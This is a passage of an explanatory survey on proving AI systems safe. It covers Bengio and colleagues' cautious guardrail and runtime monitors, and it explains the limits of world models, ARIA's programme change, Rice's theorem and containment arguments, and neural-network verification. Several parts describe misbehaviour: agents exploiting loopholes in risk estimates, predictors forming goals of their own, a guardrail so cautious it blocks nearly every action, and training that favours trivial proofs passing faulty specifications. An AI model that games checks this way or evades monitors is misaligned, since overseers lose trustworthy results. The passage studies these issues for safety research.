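Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game with ten actions. The agent seeks high rewards, but any reward above a threshold sets off an explosion, so its incentives conflict with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 moves, a very small α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the weighted average of the theories, which has no such guarantee.

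Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per move, since 25 moves at that risk make an explosion 93% likely. Keeping the risk below 1% per game would require a limit of about 0.04% per move.

Another difficulty is that one theory might predict when harm happens and another might predict when somebody records it. The two fit the data equally well until the records go wrong, and after that the theory about records fits better. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the set until the records first go wrong. A system that counts tampering with the records as harm could therefore try to avoid tampering from the start.

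Exact calculations over all theories are usually too slow, so a neural network would have to estimate the risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent might find loopholes in that estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related danger that the network making the predictions might develop goals of its own. The paper's guardrail blocks any action that raises the odds of harm too far above the odds if the agent abstains. For example, a rule against more than doubling the odds would allow the probability of harm to rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10% to 18%.

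They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare, and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Under assumptions about both rarity and training rewards, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. How training selects among possible predictors determines whether dangerous ones are rare enough in practice. The same question was open for catastrophic proxies.

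The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures harm by what the evidence supports, which may differ from what is true. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a perfectly honest predictor could approve an action that causes it.

### Does reality still fit the model?

Engineers can keep testing a model while the system runs. Suppose the grid model implies that, in any second, demand has at most a 1% chance of moving the frequency by more than 0.1 hertz, whatever has happened before. A monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 10 after each second with such a jump, and by 10/11 after every other second. If the model is right, the score doesn't rise on average, because 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 10/11 = 1. An alarm that goes off when the score reaches 20 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever giving a false alarm, however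 long the monitor runs. If jumps happen in 10% of seconds instead, the average time until the alarm goes off is between 21 and 37 seconds.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a running test of this general kind to check whether a learned safety certificate still holds. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test whole sets of models and prove that, within one class of monitors, theirs detect a mismatch about as fast as possible in the long run. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) learns the models from data and proves that its monitors converge to an ideal one.

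An alarm is useful only if the system has something safe to do next. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds a check on whether the backup plan is still feasible.

These monitors can't warn of an error whose first sign is the disaster itself. Suppose jumps above 0.25 hertz happen once in a million seconds, or about every 12 days, instead of once in 100 million. The first jump could push the grid out of its safe range.

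### Can anyone model people, bodies and societies?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the most concerning AI threats are too complex to represent in symbols. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

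Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting conditions are also hard to measure. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A model of misinformation might have to include anyone who could read a chatbot's answer, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody shows it out of context.

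*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software testing tool, argues that using a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that effort studying specific threats directly.

Defenders of the design reply that a model can be cautious without being exact. The grid model puts a limit on demand instead of predicting it. Similarly, a machine that makes DNA could reject any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but nobody would have to simulate a human body.

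This reply works only if the designers know every important route to harm. A toxin, for example, doesn't need to enter cells the way a virus does. According to the talk, much of biology remains unknown, including the function of about 40% of human RNA. So the dispute is mainly about whether anyone can know that a set of models is wide enough. That may be possible for a grid, because its physics is well understood and there are years of records. Nobody has a comparable list of possibilities for a human mind, and defenders generally accept that the design doesn't suit chatbots.

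The essay's criticism applies to two of the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give. One asks for a limit on the risk of harmful uses of any given DNA sequence, and the other is an AI system that designs ways to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. A commenter makes the partly fair objection that the essay attacks a stronger claim than theirs, since they mention DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is much narrower than proving that a sequence is harmless.

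Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't make the model accurate. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate model of the world must be possible. But such a system needs to understand only one route to harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The system's model may also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

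### Why ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team developing AI for this work. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably learn many of the necessary skills anyway. The essay on limitations had predicted that AI would give major help only once it was superintelligent, if at all. That prediction now looks too pessimistic for writing proofs and software, but better proofs don't supply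 the missing measurements of bodies or societies.

By May 2026, Ammann had become programme director and published a new plan. The £18 million meant for specialised AI now pays for open-source tools that help people and AI systems write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

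Neither of the stated reasons is that the physical world proved too hard to model. But a model can match software more closely than anything else, because software's rules are already written in code. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

The programme still aims to cover physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a team that interviewed more than 80 professionals to model pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The plan suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the economy, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. One of its open questions is how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity.

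## Can a powerful learned system be proved to meet a specification?

A trained neural network is easier to model than an electricity grid. It consists of a long list of numbers and fixed rules for multiplying and adding them. Its developers have all of these, so they start with a model that is exact apart from rounding errors. The hard part is proving anything useful about it. The engineers behind the verified helicopter software wrote it so that proofs would be possible, but a network's numbers are found by training rather than written by anyone with proofs in mind.

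### A program that contradicts its checker

At first sight, a theorem from 1953 rules out proofs about powerful AI altogether. Suppose somebody builds a checker that reads the code of any program and always gives a correct verdict, either "harmful" or "harmless". A troublemaker could then do the following:

1. Write a program that contains the checker and can reproduce its own code.
2. Have the program run the checker on that code.
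3. If the verdict is "harmless", the program does something harmful. If the verdict is "harmful", it stops without doing anything.

Either way the verdict is wrong, so no such checker can exist. *Rice's theorem* extends this result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the theorem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They assume this AI could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Predicting whether it will do harm then requires solving the halting problem, as in Nayebi's proof about corrigibility. They add that existing verification methods work only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system meant to help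 with epidemics or climate change can't work under such restrictions.

But as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes, the proof applies only to arbitrary programs. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no method can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. CSER also suggests designing AI that never runs arbitrary programs, though this is harder now that coding agents routinely write and run new ones.

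*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues also applies to this argument. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

The theorem also allows a checker that can answer "don't know". Such a checker approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, so it never approves a harmful program, but it sometimes rejects harmless ones. If the troublemaker's program does harm only after the verdict "harmless", it is one of those rejected. The checker can never truthfully give that verdict, so the program always stops without doing harm. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this kind of checker by definition, because their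 control strategy has to allow everything that isn't harmful. They correctly conclude that some small rate of error will always remain, but all of the errors can be rejections of harmless programs.

### Building the guarantee in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that engineers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties, rather than check an arbitrary AI afterwards. Their simplest design adds a filter to any system that always finishes running. A judge program checks each output, and the filter replaces any rejected output with a standard one that the judge accepts. Every output therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the system inside does.

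One of their examples is a network that outputs the probability that a picture shows a cat. Limiting its output to between 0 and 1 guarantees a valid probability, but the network can still output 0.99 for a picture of a dog. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, which is another proxy. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

They also assume that every input has an acceptable output, which may be false for a self-driving car that is about to crash whatever it does. And the filter examines one output at a time, so the judge won't detect that an agent is entering the code to a safe if each output is a single digit.

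Agents act in loops that might run forever, so Melo and colleagues require the system to stop after a limited number of steps. This makes its properties decidable, because in principle someone could try every input. In practice this is rarely feasible. A 12-character message has 2^96 possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

A system can sometimes be proved safe even if it never stops. The grid controller runs indefinitely, yet a few lines of algebra prove it safe throughout. They accept that stopping doesn't make a system safe, since it could do damage before it stops or start a second program that keeps running.

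They suggest enforcing the limit with either a counter that cuts the system off or a utility function with a penalty that grows over time. The counter works whatever the system's objective is, but the utility function works only if the system maximises it, and training may not produce such a system.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that an AI that rewrites itself keeps turning into a different system. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though it can take impossibly long, but checking all finite systems at once is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even when the present version is known to be, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

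That claim doesn't follow from the theorem behind it, which covers systems whose present safety is unknown. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program is "safe" if it finishes on every input, and each update produces a program that finishes on at most one input. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe can predict that the next will be unsafe.

The theorem also assumes an update rule that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Engineers could choose a different rule, under which the system installs a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe and will keep the checker. Then if the first version is safe, so is every later one. These proofs are hard to find, though, and the system can't change without them.

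### Does a safe superintelligence exist in principle?

There is a short argument that a superintelligent system could, in theory, be good for humanity, which some people doubt. Suppose the controller at the railway junction has ten on/off sensors, so it can face 1,024 situations, and has four switch settings available in each. A table that lists one setting for every situation is a complete policy. There are 4^1,024 such tables, or about 10^616. Because that number is finite, at least one table has the highest expected true value.

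The same reasoning applies to a machine that advises a government. It can receive only finitely many messages and give only finitely many answers. Some table therefore lists the answer that the wisest possible team of people would give to each message, and a machine that follows this table does at least as well as the team would.

The argument shows that good outcomes and very capable machines are logically compatible, but only under generous assumptions. It assumes that true value ranks outcomes consistently, which the theorems about populations give reason to doubt. It also treats the machine as a table of answers, although a real machine takes time, gives off heat and may alter itself. A table for messages of 12 characters would need about 8 × 10^28 rows, so any real machine would have to compress it. Critics also object to calling the table a superintelligence. If the word means whatever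 produces the best outcome, the conclusion is true almost by definition, and it doesn't address the doubts of a sceptic who means a system that outperforms people at everything.

Even if every assumption holds, the argument doesn't show how to find the right table. Picking one table out of 4^1,024 takes 2,048 bits, two for each of the 1,024 situations, and each pair of bits records which of the four settings is best in that situation. Recognising the right table is just as hard, because an inspector would have to know the best setting for every row.

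### Why training misses its own target

Developers don't search through tables. They set an objective and train a network on it, and it is tempting to assume that the result maximises the objective. Maier and colleagues call this the *objective satisfaction assumption* and argue that it is false in every realistic case. To see how their three sources of error add up, here are some invented figures for a network that should classify images:

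| Function | Error rate on real images |
|---|---|
| Best possible function | 0% |
| Best function this network could represent | 0.2% |
| Function that best fits the training data | 1.5% |
| Function that training produces | 1.2% |

The first step, 0.2 points, is the approximation error. The second, 1.3 points, is the estimation error, which comes from limited data. The last, −0.3 points, is the optimisation error. It can be negative because a network that stops training early may do better on new images than one that fits its training data as closely as possible. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, but their conclusion still holds, because the total can't be negative and in practice is above zero.

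They also mention that a system can change the world it learned from, an effect their framework leaves out. For example, a recommendation service can alter its users' tastes, and its training data then no longer describe those users.

Theorems about the policy that maximises an objective therefore don't automatically apply to a trained network. The one-line guarantee can allow for a choice that scores γ below the maximum, but someone still has to bound γ in situations the training data never covered. A proof about the finished network avoids this problem because it holds however the network was trained.

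### What can verifiers prove about a trained network?

Take a tiny network that receives one sensor reading x between 0 and 1 and outputs

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

Each max(0, …) is a common type of artificial neuron called a *ReLU*, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 0.6. The simplest method finds each neuron's range separately. The first is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method ignores that the second neuron is never 0 when the first is 1.

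Dividing the input into ten equal ranges lowers the bound to at most 0.6 in each, which completes the proof. But a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and dividing each into ten would create 10^3,072 cases. Better methods divide the problem by whether each neuron is on or off. When x is below 0.5, the second neuron is off and y = x. When x is above 0.5, the second neuron is on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So two cases are enough to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. The number of cases can still double with every extra neuron, so verifiers use quick bounds to rule out as many as they can.

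Researchers compare these tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and more than 3,600 problems. These are some of the problems, though not necessarily ones that a tool solved:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone's flight is stable |
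| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Its plans break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Image classifiers (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if certain pixels change slightly |

Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, are especially hard to verify. The ones in the table were made shallow and narrow for this reason, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Large language models have millions of times as many parameters.

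Each image problem also covers only small changes to one picture, so a proof for that picture guarantees nothing about any other picture. No problem in the competition resembles proving that a chatbot will never help someone build a weapon, because nobody can write that requirement as a range of pixel values.

Even a verdict of "proved" may be wrong. A tool that refutes a claim must supply an input that breaks it, and the organisers check this by running the network on that input. But a verdict of "proved" stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain only 10 for a right one, which discourages guessing. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a case very close to the limit can come out differently when the network is run.

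The second-placed tool, vibecheck, is largely the work of AI. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A fault in such a tool could produce a false "proved" result that nobody notices.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

An alternative is to work out what algorithm a network has learned and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small, single-layer transformers. The networks took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and had to output the largest. They had learned to attend far more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and to copy whatever they attended to.

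There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and compare the result with shorter proofs:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into three parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the algorithm it learned | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. All three proofs cover the network's behaviour on every input, unlike the image proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of explanations, in which a good explanation should allow a proof that is both short and tight.

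The shortest proof does badly because, to be valid, it has to assume that the parts of the network left out of the explanation cause as much error as possible. Suppose ten parts each add an unexplained error of 0.1 in one direction or the other. If the directions were random, the errors would mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 1. With 100 parts, the total would be about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle, and it is likely to be worse in networks with many layers.

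An average accuracy is also a weak guarantee when some mistakes are disastrous. An exact accuracy of 99.92% means the networks are wrong about 800 times in a million, which is far too often if each mistake destroys a million times as much value as a success creates.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Ordinary programs are much easier to verify than neural networks, and AI has changed their verification the most. Writing formal proofs used to take experts so long that they verified very little software. AI systems can now write long ones, which a small program can check step by step. As proofs take less time to write, mistakes in the theorem itself become a larger share of the remaining risk.

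Suppose engineers ask an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that it works. Their first specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. The table shows what happens to the list 3, 1, 3 as they add requirements one at a time.

| Requirement added | A faulty program that still passes | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
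| It has the same length as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only values from the input | Repeat the first value | 3, 3, 3 |
| It contains every value from the input | Replace each duplicate with the smallest value, then sort | 1, 1, 3 |
| It contains each value as often as the input does | None | 1, 3, 3 |

Every faulty program in the table has a correct proof. An empty list is in ascending order because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification is a proxy for what the engineers want, and the empty list is a loophole in it. Training that rewarded a system for every proof the checker accepted would favour programs like the one that returns an empty list, since they are the easiest to write and verify. A system that also wrote its own specification could make the task arbitrarily easy.

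Even the last row is incomplete, because it specifies the output but not how long the program may take or what else it may do to the computer. Some proofs show only that the answer is right if the program finishes, which is also true of a program that runs forever.

The most direct way to find such gaps is to look for a wrong program that passes, as in the table, and AI systems can help with the search. Engineers can also check whether the specification implies the results it should. For example, it should imply that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3, 3, and the first four versions don't. For sorting, engineers can also prove that only one output satisfies the final version for any given list.

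Auditors also check that the assumptions can all be true at once. If someone mistakenly assumed that changes in demand on the grid were always below 0.25 hertz and always above 0.3 hertz, every controller would have a valid proof of safety, because anything follows from a contradiction.

A larger proof can expose a gap in the specification used for a smaller one. Suppose a second program looks up a customer's number in the sorted list. If the sorting specification allows an empty list, a proof that the second program always finds existing customers will fail, which reveals the mistake. If the larger proof succeeds despite a gap, the gap didn't matter for that purpose. People then need to audit closely only the specification of the whole system and the *trusted base*, which is everything that could make a false proof pass, such as the checker and the hardware.

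This technique works when the whole system has a simpler purpose than its parts. It helps much less with human values, because there is no simpler, higher-level requirement to check a specification of them against. One suggestion is to leave people out of the top-level specification and let the system build its own model of them while pursuing a simpler goal. That goal would be easier to audit but would be another proxy for human values.
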